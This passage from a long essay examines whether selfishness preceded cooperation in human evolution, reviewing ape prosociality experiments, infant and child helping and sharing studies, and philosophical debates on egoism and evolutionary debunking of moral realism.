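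The position of the food mattered more. In Louisiana, the odds of a generous choice nearly doubled when that option was on the right. The Texas chimpanzees paid attention to their own food, choosing it more than nine times in ten when the other option gave them nothing, but they may not have paid attention to their partners' food. Before the tests, the chimpanzees had learned that they could get food only from the nearer tray or their own side, which may have taught them to ignore the rest of the apparatus. Critics also pointed out that Silk and colleagues had not shown that their test could detect concern for a partner where one would expect it.

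Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, used a simpler test and found the opposite. Seven females each chose between tokens of two colours. An experimenter gave food to both the chooser and her partner in exchange for one colour, but only to the chooser for the other. According to Emory University's *Chimpanzees are spontaneously generous after all* (2011), the partners sat close together and the researchers wrapped the banana in noisy paper so that the chooser would easily notice her partner eating. Choosers were less generous to partners that begged persistently or spat water at them, which suggests that they were not just giving in to pressure.

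Emory University called the preference overwhelming, but National Geographic gave more modest figures: about 59 per cent of choices were generous when a partner was present and 46 per cent when she was absent. By these averages, the odds of a generous choice were about 1.7 times as high with a partner. Silk and colleagues reported statistical ranges that extend up to about 1.6 in Louisiana and 1.4 in Texas. So the two studies seem to disagree, but less than words like "indifferent" and "overwhelming" suggest.

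Tomasello did not accept the new result. He told The New York Times (2011) that Horner's team had run all the control sessions after the test sessions, so the chimpanzees might have grown tired of the generous token by then. He concluded that chimpanzees help others but do not give up food for them.

### Why the experiments disagree

In some tests, the animals may be responding to food rather than to partners. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees slightly preferred an option that also fed a partner. The preference disappeared when the other option displayed just as much food but the partner couldn't get the extra piece, so the chimpanzees had apparently been drawn to the larger amount of food. This could make chimpanzees look generous in a test with visible food, but it is less likely to explain Horner's result, because her chimpanzees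 picked coloured tokens.

Studies also differ in the tasks they give the animals. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* reports more generous behaviour in tests where one animal needs help than in tests where an animal chooses who gets food. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human whether or not they got a reward. The chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. An animal's goal is obvious when it is in difficulty, but may not be when the test involves a tray of food on the far side of an apparatus.

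This distinction doesn't resolve all the conflicts. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* describes two experiments in which chimpanzees controlled whether another chimpanzee could get food. They showed no preference for either helping or spite, according to the University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism*.

Past interactions between two animals can also affect whether one helps the other. In *Chimpanzees provide benefits to conspecifics after receiving assistance* (2015), a trained partner passed up food for itself alone and left the choice to the subject. The subject then chose to feed both of them about 75 per cent of the time. When a human gave it the same choice, it chose at random. Only six of twelve chimpanzees passed the training needed to take part, but the result is consistent with chimpanzees returning favours. Silk and colleagues'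 chimpanzees in Texas had little chance to do so because the actor and the recipient never changed places.

In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues let chimpanzees choose whom to benefit. The chimpanzees gave up valuable resources to others, which is hard to reconcile with Tomasello's summary. How much they gave varied between neighbouring communities, so a single figure for the species may describe only the group that researchers tested.

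More recent work has moved away from the choice between two trays. Rambler's *Шимпанзе оказались дальновиднее людей в управлении ресурсами*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could dip sticks into a pool of yogurt. A lid closed if they removed every stick, so at least one animal had to hold back for the others to keep eating. Pairs soon lost the yogurt. Groups of four left a stick in place an average of 83 seconds longer than pairs, and tolerant groups did better. Success also depended on whether high-ranking animals restrained themselves, which fits Boehm's view that dominant individuals are a serious obstacle to cooperation.

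*Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends* (Bassi, 2026) reports on 26 chimpanzees that had opportunities to take food from one another. They stole less often from friends (61 per cent of the time) than from others (70 per cent). As of October 2026, the evidence still supported neither the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to one another nor the view that they are generous.

### Bonobos and their neighbours

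Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, but they often treat neighbouring groups very differently. Chimpanzee groups are mostly hostile to each other, and chimpanzees sometimes kill members of other groups. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, studied wild bonobo groups that meet, groom one another and share food.

According to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*, 16 per cent of the alliances that bonobos formed to attack another bonobo included members of different groups, and 6 per cent of food sharing was between groups. Only about one in seven of the bonobos that shared food with an outsider got food back. This is evidence against simple exchange, though the outsiders may have returned other favours or repaid the food when nobody was watching. Bonobos that cooperated most within their own group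 also tended to seek out cooperative members of the other group. The bonobos thus created assortment by choosing whom to spend time with.

These bonobos recognise separate groups but tolerate outsiders, as Samuni, Langergraber and Surbeck (2022) found in *Characterization of Pan social systems reveals in-group/out-group distinction and out-group tolerance*. Bonobos are not gentle in general, however. A study of 189 apes in 22 zoo groups found no difference in how often bonobos and chimpanzees were aggressive, as CNA's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* reported in March 2026. Male chimpanzees were responsible for most of the aggression in their groups, while bonobos of both sexes attacked, mainly targeting males. The most and the least aggressive groups were both bonobo groups. Wild populations may differ from these zoo groups.

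Halk TV's *Maymunlar cehennemi*, a Turkish news report, describes what researchers believe is the first documented death of a bonobo infant after an encounter between groups. Members of one group attacked a mother from another and took her 52-day-old baby, which died a day later. The researchers did not call the death a deliberate killing, because poor nutrition may have contributed. We can learn little from one case about how often such deaths occur, but it counts against treating living bonobos as unchanged descendants of a peaceful ancestor.

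*The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* notes that captive bonobos have opened doors so that others could eat with them, but did not actively give food in the kind of choice test used with chimpanzees. The strongest evidence of generosity comes from much more distant relatives of humans, South and Central American monkeys that help raise one another's young. Silk and colleagues had suggested that generosity might turn up in such species. If so, a species' generosity may depend more on how it raises its young than on how closely it is related to humans.

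### What the last common ancestor was like

The last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos lived at least six million years ago. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated much later, probably between one and two million years ago. Taking gorillas as the more distant relative, and counting gains and losses of a behaviour as equally likely, parsimony gives these results:

| Living species that show the behaviour | Changes needed if the ancestor had it | Changes needed if it did not |
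|---|---|---|
| Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, but not gorillas | 1 | 2 |
| Humans and bonobos only | 2 | 2 |
| Humans only | 2 | 1 |

Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all live in groups, form alliances and comfort one another, so their common ancestor probably did too. For *Primate harmony*, Brooker and Clay filmed 116 chimpanzees and bonobos waiting for food at two African sanctuaries. Those that embraced, patted or kissed others while waiting spent more time feeding peacefully beside them. Brooker and Clay date this behaviour to at least six million years ago. Comparing chimpanzees and bonobos alone would trace it back only to when those two species separated, so the older date depends on human reassurance having the same origin.

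If gorillas lack friendly contact between groups, it belongs in the second row, and parsimony doesn't favor either explanation of its origin. Peaceful relations could be old and chimpanzees could have lost them, or humans and bonobos could have evolved them separately. Separate origins are possible. *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins* (Samuni, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that bottlenose dolphins also give costly help to members of other groups, and dolphins are too distantly related for this to be a shared inheritance. In a commentary quoted in AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023), Silk also cautioned against relying on bonobos, because chimpanzees seem closer to humans in some ways. They hunt and use tools more often than bonobos do, and their males form strong bonds.

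Norms that apply to everyone in a group, with blame for those who break them, appear to belong in the table's third row. If they do, the second of Tomasello's steps came after the human line had separated. This placement is less secure than it looks in the table, because researchers have tested apes for generosity far more thoroughly than they have looked for norms.

None of these reconstructions describes a purely selfish ancestor. Individuals surely competed, and some probably took food by force, as chimpanzees and bonobos do now, but they also had allies, and mothers cared for their young for years. All mammal mothers feed their young milk, so a stage in which no individual gave anything to another would have to be older than the first mammals and could not have come just before human cooperation.

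## Evidence from children

Newborns depend on other people for food, warmth and protection and can do nothing for them in return. Hall goes further, claiming that children start out disposed to exploit others and that the people around them have to socialise them out of it.

### What Hall's claim rests on

Hall attributes the claim to developmental psychologists but names no study. He repeats a remark by the science writer Matt Ridley that two-year-olds, like vervet monkeys, have no capacity for empathy. He adds that the law does not hold small children responsible for their actions. He also says brain scans show that consideration for others' feelings is still becoming part of how people plan up to the age of twenty.

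Evidence from children only weakly supports the claim that selfishness evolves before cooperation. The law excuses small children because they understand little about consequences and have poor self-control, which would be true of even a very kind child. A capacity that keeps developing until age twenty may already exist at age one. A baby can hardly "lie", since lying requires some idea of what another person believes.

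Hall's evolutionary reasoning, that children come prepared for the nastiest society they might meet, is more interesting. It makes sense if a child loses more by wrongly expecting kindness than by wrongly expecting hostility, which may be so for a six-year-old competing with other children for food. It is harder to believe of a baby, because a baby that nobody cares for dies whatever its disposition. All the babies who lived to have children of their own had at least one person willing to feed them, so selection had little opportunity to fit babies for a society without kindness. (Competing with brothers and sisters for that person's attention is another matter.)

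Researchers can test this reasoning's prediction that children everywhere start out about equally selfish, then come to differ in how selfish they are as they adjust to their own societies.

### Toddlers who help strangers

*Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) presents the best-known evidence against the claim that selfishness comes first. In the study, 24 children aged 18 months were in a room with an unfamiliar adult who kept running into small difficulties. In one situation, the adult accidentally dropped an object and could not reach it. In a control version, the adult threw the object down on purpose and showed no interest in getting it back. A toddler who just likes handing things to people would do so in both versions.

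Nearly all the children helped at least once, although they got nothing for it, and in several situations they helped more when the adult had a problem than in the control. Three young chimpanzees also helped, but only in the easier tasks, according to the Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands*. In Warneken and colleagues' 2007 experiments, infants helped about as often as chimpanzees did, with or without a reward and even when helping took some effort.

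Warneken and Tomasello conclude that this kind of helping takes both an understanding of the other person's goal and an altruistic motive. They seem to be right about the understanding, but the altruistic motive is less certain, since a toddler may join in with what adults are doing because it is fun.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Are Babies Born Good?* describes a Harvard experiment, nicknamed the "Big Mother Study", that tested whether small children help only because they are told to. The children helped whether or not a parent told them to, and even when no parent was there. This rules out obedience during the experiment, but not earlier teaching. By 18 months, children have watched adults help them and each other many thousands of times, and have probably often been praised for handing things over.

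Toddlers do not need instructions or rewards to be helpful, which refutes the claim that they are simply selfish until somebody trains them. They also pull each other's hair and fight over toys, as the same magazine article points out. Hall is right that toddlers grab things, but he leaves out that they also help others at the same age.

### Infants who seemed to prefer helpers

Moral evaluation is less likely to come from teaching if it appears well before the first birthday. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported such early evaluation in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

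Many similar studies followed, with puppets that opened boxes or returned dropped balls. Several found the same preference, but others did not. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

A much larger test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that repeats well-known experiments. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports its fourth project, which Hamlin helped to lead. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants between about five and a half and ten and a half months old, and the analysis included 567 of them. All the laboratories showed the same videos of the hill scene. Of the infants who saw a character trying to climb,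 49 per cent chose the helper. The others saw a lifeless object pushed up or down, and 56 per cent of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

The percentages imply that about 300 infants saw the social version. With that many, chance would rarely move the result by more than six points in either direction. The test was therefore large enough to detect a preference of 60 or 65 per cent, let alone the 93 per cent found in the original experiment.

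### What the failed replication means

Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, set out two explanations for the result in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The first is that the original finding and the later successes were false positives or depended on some unnoticed feature of the displays. The second is that the preference is real but this video was a bad way to elicit it, for instance because it moved too fast for infants to follow. The number of infants tested doesn't rule out the second explanation, because they all watched the same set of stimuli. Frank thought both explanations had to stay open, and he admitted that the second isn't comforting either, since a group of experts had designed the video to elicit the preference.

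McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) add in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that the pandemic may have affected the results in unknown ways. Madeline Reinecke pointed out in PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* that showing every baby the same presentation has strengths but could also change how babies engage with the characters.

The pooled results of all the studies are more favourable. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint written partly in response to the failure, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers and estimates that 64 per cent prefer the kinder character, with a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The preference was about equally strong in older and younger infants, but it differed between live shows and films.

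There is some reason not to put much weight on the 64 per cent figure. Studies with larger samples found smaller effects, as one would expect if small studies tend to be published when they succeed but not when they fail. The preprint detected no such bias, but Margoni and Surian (2018) did in an earlier analysis, and they found the pattern of results in experiments with 16 infants particularly suspicious.

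Some laboratories still find the effect. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants recorded puppet shows over video calls. One rabbit always returned a bear's dropped ball, and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds compared with 6.6 for the other. So video by itself does not eliminate the preference. However, looking is a different measure from reaching, and McMillan and colleagues warn that a long look may reflect interest, surprise or confusion as well as liking.

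The same experiments found that the preference is fragile, even when characters behave much more consistently than real people do. When one rabbit behaved out of character only in the last of five shows, just 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether there was any preference. When the out-of-character act came first instead, there was no sign of a preference.

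Even if infants do prefer helpers, this would be weak evidence against a selfish start, because a completely selfish infant would also have reason to prefer those more likely to help it. For the developmental claim, toddlers picking up objects that strangers have dropped matters more than infants reaching for a helper puppet.

### Children who keep the sweets

The evidence for Hall's view comes from how children share. In *Egalitarianism in Young Children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) gave Swiss children aged three to eight a series of choices about sweets. In the most demanding one, a child could keep two sweets or give one of them to an unseen partner. About 9 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with about 45 per cent of the seven- and eight-year-olds when the partner came from their own school.

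The older children's generosity in this game reflected a stronger preference for equality rather than greater kindness. The same preference made them less generous in another game, where the child got one sweet either way and chose whether the partner got one or two. The older children tended to choose one each, which left the partner with one sweet fewer and gained the child nothing.

Swiss children may not be typical. House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies*, ran similar games with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders, horticulturalists and city dwellers. When children lost nothing by giving, they gave steadily more often with age, in much the same way in every society. When giving left them with less, they gave less often as they approached middle childhood, again in all six societies.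 After that the societies diverged, with older children moving towards the behaviour of the adults around them.

Hall's reasoning predicts this divergence, which suggests that children do learn how much their society expects them to give up for others. But the timing doesn't fit his reasoning. The children became less generous between early and middle childhood, and began to diverge only from that low point. The youngest may have looked more generous than they were, because a three-year-old who doesn't understand the game and picks at random will share half the time. The Swiss three-year-olds, however, clearly weren't picking at random. The two studies' results therefore conflict on how the youngest children behave, and the children's ages also varied between societies.

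### Why helping and sharing give different answers

A child can care about other people and still fail the sharing test. Suppose a girl values another child getting a sweet k times as much as getting it herself. Handing an adult a dropped object takes her only a few seconds, so she will do it even if k is tiny. In the sharing test, she has to give up a sweet so that another child can have one. If all sweets are worth the same to her, she shares only if k is at least 1, which means caring about an unseen child at least as much as about herself. If her second sweet is worth half as much as her first, k still has to be at least a half. Many adults would fail the same test if the stakes were larger.

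So the same mild concern for others leads a toddler to help and a four-year-old to keep both sweets. The games show that young children's concern is limited, but a child who keeps both sweets may have a k of either zero or 0.4.

The burden on the child isn't the whole explanation, because the infants tested by Warneken and colleagues went on helping when it took effort. What the child has to give up probably matters too. A toddler has no use for the object an adult has dropped, but she wants the sweet herself. As in the chimpanzee tests, the need is also easier to see when someone is visibly stuck. According to The Psychologist, Tomasello and colleagues made a related point, that chimpanzees compete so fiercely over food that a food test may be a poor way to look for altruism.

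How children get the goods also seems to matter. Smithsonian Magazine reports that children behaved more fairly after working on a task together, whether the reward was Gummy Bears or rye bread, which they hated. In the laboratory games, an experimenter hands out sweets that the children have not earned. This difference would be expected if, as Tomasello argues, fairness in human evolution began between foraging partners, but parents who insist on fair shares after joint work could also produce it.

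### Childhood order and evolutionary order

Even if every child began life selfish, that would be weak evidence about human ancestors. In the nineteenth century, the biologist Ernst Haeckel argued that a developing animal passes through the forms of its ancestors in order. Biologists long ago abandoned this idea as a general rule, because selection can alter any stage of life, including the earliest.

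Traits do not necessarily appear in childhood in the order they evolved. Honeybee larvae are fed before they feed others, but larvae could not have depended on adults for food before adults began providing it. Sexual reproduction is far older than mammals, yet humans become capable of it only at puberty. Selfishness in infancy might be an adaptation to being small and dependent, and generosity that requires sacrifice might appear late because three-year-olds have little to give and nobody relies on them for help.

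Culture complicates matters further because it begins to act at birth. In the first ManyBabies project, as McMillan and colleagues recount, infants generally preferred the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. The recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up with that language showed a stronger preference. If a few months of experience can alter something as basic as which speech a baby prefers, then neither an 18-month-old who helps nor a four-year-old who keeps two sweets shows us human nature before upbringing. Researchers also cannot start again from an ancestor in a clean vial, as Rainey did with his bacteria, because children need adults to survive, and adults bring their customs with them.

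Warneken and Tomasello's findings on chimpanzees are better evidence about ancestry than their findings on toddlers. The young chimpanzees helped, which suggests that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have been able to help too, though these chimpanzees had grown up around human keepers.

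## What an evolutionary origin implies about motives and moral truth

People sometimes draw two conclusions from the claim that selfishness evolved before cooperation. One is that humans are still selfish underneath, however kindly they behave. The other is that their moral beliefs are unjustified, because evolution favors beliefs that help people reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true.

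The argument about motives runs roughly as follows:

1. Human ancestors were selfish before they cooperated.
2. Evolution adds new traits on top of old ones and leaves the old ones in place.
3. So beneath people's cooperative habits, their basic motives are still selfish.

The second premise does not hold in general. Whales descend from animals that walked on land, but nobody thinks whales are still really land animals. The first premise is also doubtful, since the apes that humans descended from already had allies and cared for their young for years. The argument is old and popular, and its best-known critics disagree about where it goes wrong.

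### Huxley, Kropotkin and the veneer

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley sharply contrasted nature with ethics in *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 Oxford lecture. Early humans, he said, won the struggle for existence by seizing whatever they could and holding on to it, using qualities they shared with "the ape and the tiger". In an organised society these qualities became defects, and civilised people now call them sins and punish them as crimes. Huxley called the struggle the cosmic process and thought that moral progress depends on fighting it and on helping as many people as possible to survive.

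Huxley included sociability, as well as cunning and ferocity, among the qualities that helped early humans, so his view was more complex than a selfish nature with morality laid over it. In a note to the lecture, he conceded that ethics is strictly speaking part of evolution, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. He also pointed out that wolves can hunt in packs only because they don't attack each other during the chase. In his view, humans went further by agreeing to use the force of the whole group against anyone who broke the rules.

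Huxley was mainly attacking people who used natural selection to justify ruthlessness. He said that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. Knowing how good and bad tendencies evolved therefore gives nobody a new reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley's argument also doesn't imply that kind acts have hidden selfish motives.

Peter Kropotkin, the Russian naturalist and anarchist, had begun his reply in 1890, after Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiators' show in an earlier essay. According to Kinna's *Kropotkin and Huxley*, Kropotkin thought Huxley was just restating Thomas Hobbes's war of each against all. He also thought Huxley had missed how broadly Darwin used "struggle for existence", which covers a plant's struggle against drought as well as a fight between rivals. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) recalled travelling as a young man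 through eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where the climate killed enormous numbers of animals. He had looked for bitter competition within each species and found little, but had seen much mutual help.

Kropotkin saw animals cooperate in Siberia, where one would expect cooperation because animals are few and the winters are terrible. The same species might compete more where they are crowded. He also observed only behaviour, and deer that huddle together in a blizzard may each want only to be warm. So he had good evidence against a history of purely selfish behaviour, but much weaker evidence about motives.

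A century later, the primatologist Frans de Waal attacked what he called "veneer theory", the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over an amoral nature. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he treated Huxley as its main source and made two objections. The first was that apes comfort each other and return favours, so some of the emotions behind morality are older than human culture. The second was that if people were entirely selfish, it would be hard to explain why they ever took up morality.

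The mixed results of the chimpanzee experiments slightly weaken the objection from apes. The piranha comparison has a different problem, because selfish individuals can have good reasons to agree on rules and punish those who break them, as Hobbes argued. People in such a society might behave very well while caring only about staying out of trouble. Whether morality is a veneer depends on what people want, so good behaviour alone doesn't rule that out.

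### How selection can favour unselfish motives

Evolved motives need not be selfish, even if selection favours only what serves an organism's genes. The argument that they must be leaves out evolutionary history and confuses what benefits genes with what a person wants. The taste for fatty foods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to concern for distant strangers, spread because it helped human ancestors survive, yet someone who craves chips isn't thinking about descendants. Likewise, a mother may simply want her child to be safe.

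A psychological egoist can accept this and still say that selection worked through selfish desires. Perhaps the mother helps only because the child's crying upsets her. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection is unlikely to have relied on such a roundabout motive. They compared possible motives for parental care on whether each could have arisen in the ancestors, how much energy it would use and how reliably it would get the child looked after. They found that selfish and unselfish motives differed little except in reliability.

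A parent who cares directly about her child sees that the child is in danger and wants the child to be safe. A parent who cares only about her own feelings must also become distressed, and must then conclude that helping is the best way to end the distress, when she might look away instead. Suppose that both parents always notice danger and that each later step works 99 times in 100. The parent with direct concern needs one step, from noticing to helping, while the selfish parent needs two, from noticing to distress and from distress to helping. If every failure were fatal, the child of the parent with direct concern would survive 50 dangers about 61 per cent of the time, and the selfish parent's child about 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but small differences in reliability add up over a childhood.

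Sober and Wilson thought that a parent with both selfish and unselfish motives would care for their children more reliably than a parent with only one kind, so their argument doesn't predict that parents are purely unselfish.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection could give selfish parents a belief that helping the child ends their own distress, and fix that belief so firmly that no experience would shake it. They would then help about as reliably as altruistic parents. Distress may also be a better motivator than a calm preference for the child's safety, because it is harder to ignore. How reliable each motive would have been depends on unknown facts about ancestral brains.

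In Sober and Wilson's favor, though, animals looked after their young long before any of them could have had beliefs about how to manage their own feelings. If a bird feels a simple pull to feed its chicks, it already has a direct motive to care for them, and it isn't obvious why selection would replace that motive. The argument covers only a parent's concern for offspring, so concern for strangers needs a further explanation.

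Psychologists can test human motives more directly. In experiments in the 1980s, Daniel Batson had volunteers watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Some were free to leave early, which would also have ended their own discomfort. Most of those who felt little sympathy for her left, while most of those whom Batson had led to sympathise with her offered to take the shocks. The sympathetic volunteers' choice is hard to explain if they wanted only to stop feeling upset. They might still have wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, and a good deal of later research has tested such alternatives.

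### What a selfish motive requires

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, found a flaw in egoism long before theories of evolution. In sermons published in 1726, he distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things such as food, company or esteem. People become happy largely by getting things they want as ends in themselves. Someone who wanted only happiness would have no way to get it, so self-love cannot be anyone's only desire. Another person's good may be one of the things people want, and achieving it can be as satisfying as getting food or esteem.

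Butler's argument doesn't work for every pleasure, since a baby can enjoy its first taste of sugar without already wanting sugar. The argument is also consistent with a person whose particular desires are all for his own food, comfort and status. Butler shows that concern for others fits into human psychology as easily as hunger does, but he doesn't show how much of it people have. He does give a reason to doubt that the desire for one's own happiness is the oldest motive, since that desire depends on more particular ones.

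Christine Korsgaard took the point further in a reply that de Waal printed in his 2006 book. She argued that to act from self-interest, a creature must have some idea of its own good over time and choose an action because it serves that good. A hungry animal that snatches food from another does so because it wants the food, without weighing its long-term interests against the other animal's. In her view, only a creature that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it can be selfish, and the same ability makes morality possible.

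If she is right, selfish motives are no older than reflective minds, so the argument's first premise is false as a claim about motives. The early ancestors had impulses towards food and towards their young. Selfishness and morality both became possible later, when some animals could reflect on those impulses.

This standard is arguably too high, since an animal whose impulses all concern its own food and safety cares about nobody else, whether or not it has a concept of itself. The boundary may also be unclear, because apes sometimes save a tool for later use and so may have some grasp of their own future needs. But the looser definition does little to support the claim that people are selfish underneath. An ancestor that fits it would have to predate the first mammals, and we could infer little about human motives from it, just as we can infer little about how whales move from their ancestors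 that lived on land.

### The case against moral beliefs

The second inference is harder to dismiss. Its usual form does not mention selfishness:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced which moral beliefs people hold.
2. It favoured beliefs that led to more descendants, whether or not the beliefs were true.
3. So people would probably hold much the same moral beliefs even if those beliefs were false.
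4. Anyone who learns this about a belief needs independent evidence to be justified in keeping it.
5. Nobody has such evidence for moral beliefs.
6. So moral beliefs are unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. One can accept something like it and still reject the claim that people are selfish underneath. In The New Atlantis, for example, the philosopher Michael Ruse says that selection gave people genuine, conscious altruism and that morality has no objective justification.

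Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) comes closest to the numbered argument. Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers they were slipped this pill should stop trusting the belief until they have checked it, even though it is true. Joyce thinks natural selection acted like the pill by making humans think in moral terms. He concludes that moral beliefs lack justification, but leaves open whether any are true. The blog post *Moral Skepticism Part II* (2008) notes that he treats the evolutionary premise as provisional, because moral thinking might be a product of culture instead.

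In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues instead against realism, the view that some truths about value hold whatever anyone values or would value on reflection. She points out that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return. Hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to harm the giver. One would expect these attitudes in the descendants of successful parents and partners. Street thinks that selection worked mostly on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's urge to protect its young, and that these tendencies later influenced what people judged to be right. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs they did not father, people would probably have different views about killing children.

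Realists must then say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the truth about value. If they did not, relying on our values would be like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach the island only by luck. In Street's view, careful thought would not fix the problem, because people can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which have the same origin.

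A realist could instead say that there is a connection, because ancestors who recognised moral truths left more descendants. Street thinks this is poor science. Noticing a fire helps people survive because fires burn. But parents who believed they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they cared for them. The truth of the belief adds nothing to that explanation. Her simpler account also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse, which few realists would want to attribute to the discovery of a moral truth.

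Street rejects realism but keeps moral beliefs. If moral truth depends on which values would survive a person's own scrutiny, it is not surprising that it matches values evolution helped to produce. People can still be wrong, for example if their contempt for outsiders conflicts with everything else they care about.

### How realists reply

Some critics question whether evolution explains moral beliefs as well as Street supposes. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, examines the popular theory that the incest taboo comes from an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. That aversion does not explain why the taboo is about siblings rather than childhood housemates, or why people condemn incest by others as well as avoiding it themselves. Street's examples have much the same problem. Selection for feeding one's children helps to explain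 why parents feed them, but not why parents blame a stranger who neglects hers.

Another reply is that people reason their way to some moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that belief in equal human dignity might have arisen this way, much as beliefs in physics do. Humans can do astrophysics even though selection didn't favour a talent for that either. Street answers that an ability to detect independent moral truths, like an eye, would be too specialised to arise as a side effect. That is convincing only if moral reasoning needs its own faculty, and it may need only general intelligence. Her point that moral reasoning relies on other moral judgments is stronger. A physicist can test a theory against measurements that don't depend on human instincts, but it is unclear what would play that role in ethics.

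Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that Street's argument undermines many ordinary moral beliefs, but they exempt the principle that everyone has a reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. They say natural selection cannot explain belief in this principle, so the belief's origin gives no reason to doubt it. Cofnas replies that any plausible explanation that doesn't rely on moral facts would be enough to undermine the belief, and he offers one. He makes a similar reply to Michael Huemer, who argues that societies have converged on liberal values because people have recognised that those values are correct. Cofnas thinks self-interest and the growth of empathy in richer, safer societies explain the trend equally well.

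The philosopher David Enoch offers a different argument, which does not require moral truths to have influenced evolution. He assumes that survival is generally good. Selection favours creatures that value survival, so their values will tend to match the moral truth, although neither the values nor the truth causes the other. Critics can object that Enoch's assumption is exactly the kind of value judgment in dispute. Realists can answer that defending the reliability of eyesight also requires trusting some observations. How people judge the debate depends a good deal on whether they find the comparison with eyesight fair.

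Pain looks like a good case for realists, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that pain is bad because the creature feeling it minds it. She cites patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Many realists could accept this, since they claim only that value is independent of people's beliefs, not of how things feel.

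*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out a common objection to Street's argument, that it would equally undermine independent truths about what people have reason to believe. Street accepts this implication, but many realists think it makes her argument less credible, because whether the evidence supports a theory doesn't seem to depend on anyone's attitudes.

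Realists also disagree about whether their view requires evolution to have tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that it did and argues that the three main objections fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's version of realism doesn't need this idea but faces another form of the dilemma.

Cofnas makes the most specific proposal about how evolution could have followed moral truth, building on Boehm's account of groups that punished bullies and thieves. Early humans might have worked out some moral truths by reasoning and enforced rules based on them. If punishment then shaped human instincts as Boehm describes, those instincts would have matched the truth, because the people who made the rules already knew part of it. This answers Street's challenge to explain how moral truth could have affected reproduction.

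Cofnas doubts that moral truth shaped the rules of early humans. According to the anthropological evidence, they designed their rules to protect their independence and their common interests. People can do that by knowing what they want, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. A realist could reply that protecting people's independence and common interests is a large part of what morality requires, but would have to defend that as a moral claim.

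### Whether the order matters

None of these arguments depends on whether selfishness came first. In one species, reciprocators might have spread through a population of defectors. In another, ancestors who had always shared food with relatives might have gradually begun sharing with neighbours. Suppose members of both now believe they ought to return favours. The belief is equally suspect in both species if it spread only because it helped its holders survive and reproduce, but if both came to it by recognising a truth, a selfish past does not discredit it.

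Darwin's example of the hive bees supports the same point. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he suggests that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bees are among the most cooperative animals, but a long history of cooperation would not make that belief more trustworthy. Street says that her dilemma is not especially Darwinian. Any cause that strongly influenced people's values would raise it, if that cause could explain those values without appeal to moral truth.

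### Kitcher's account of what ethics is for

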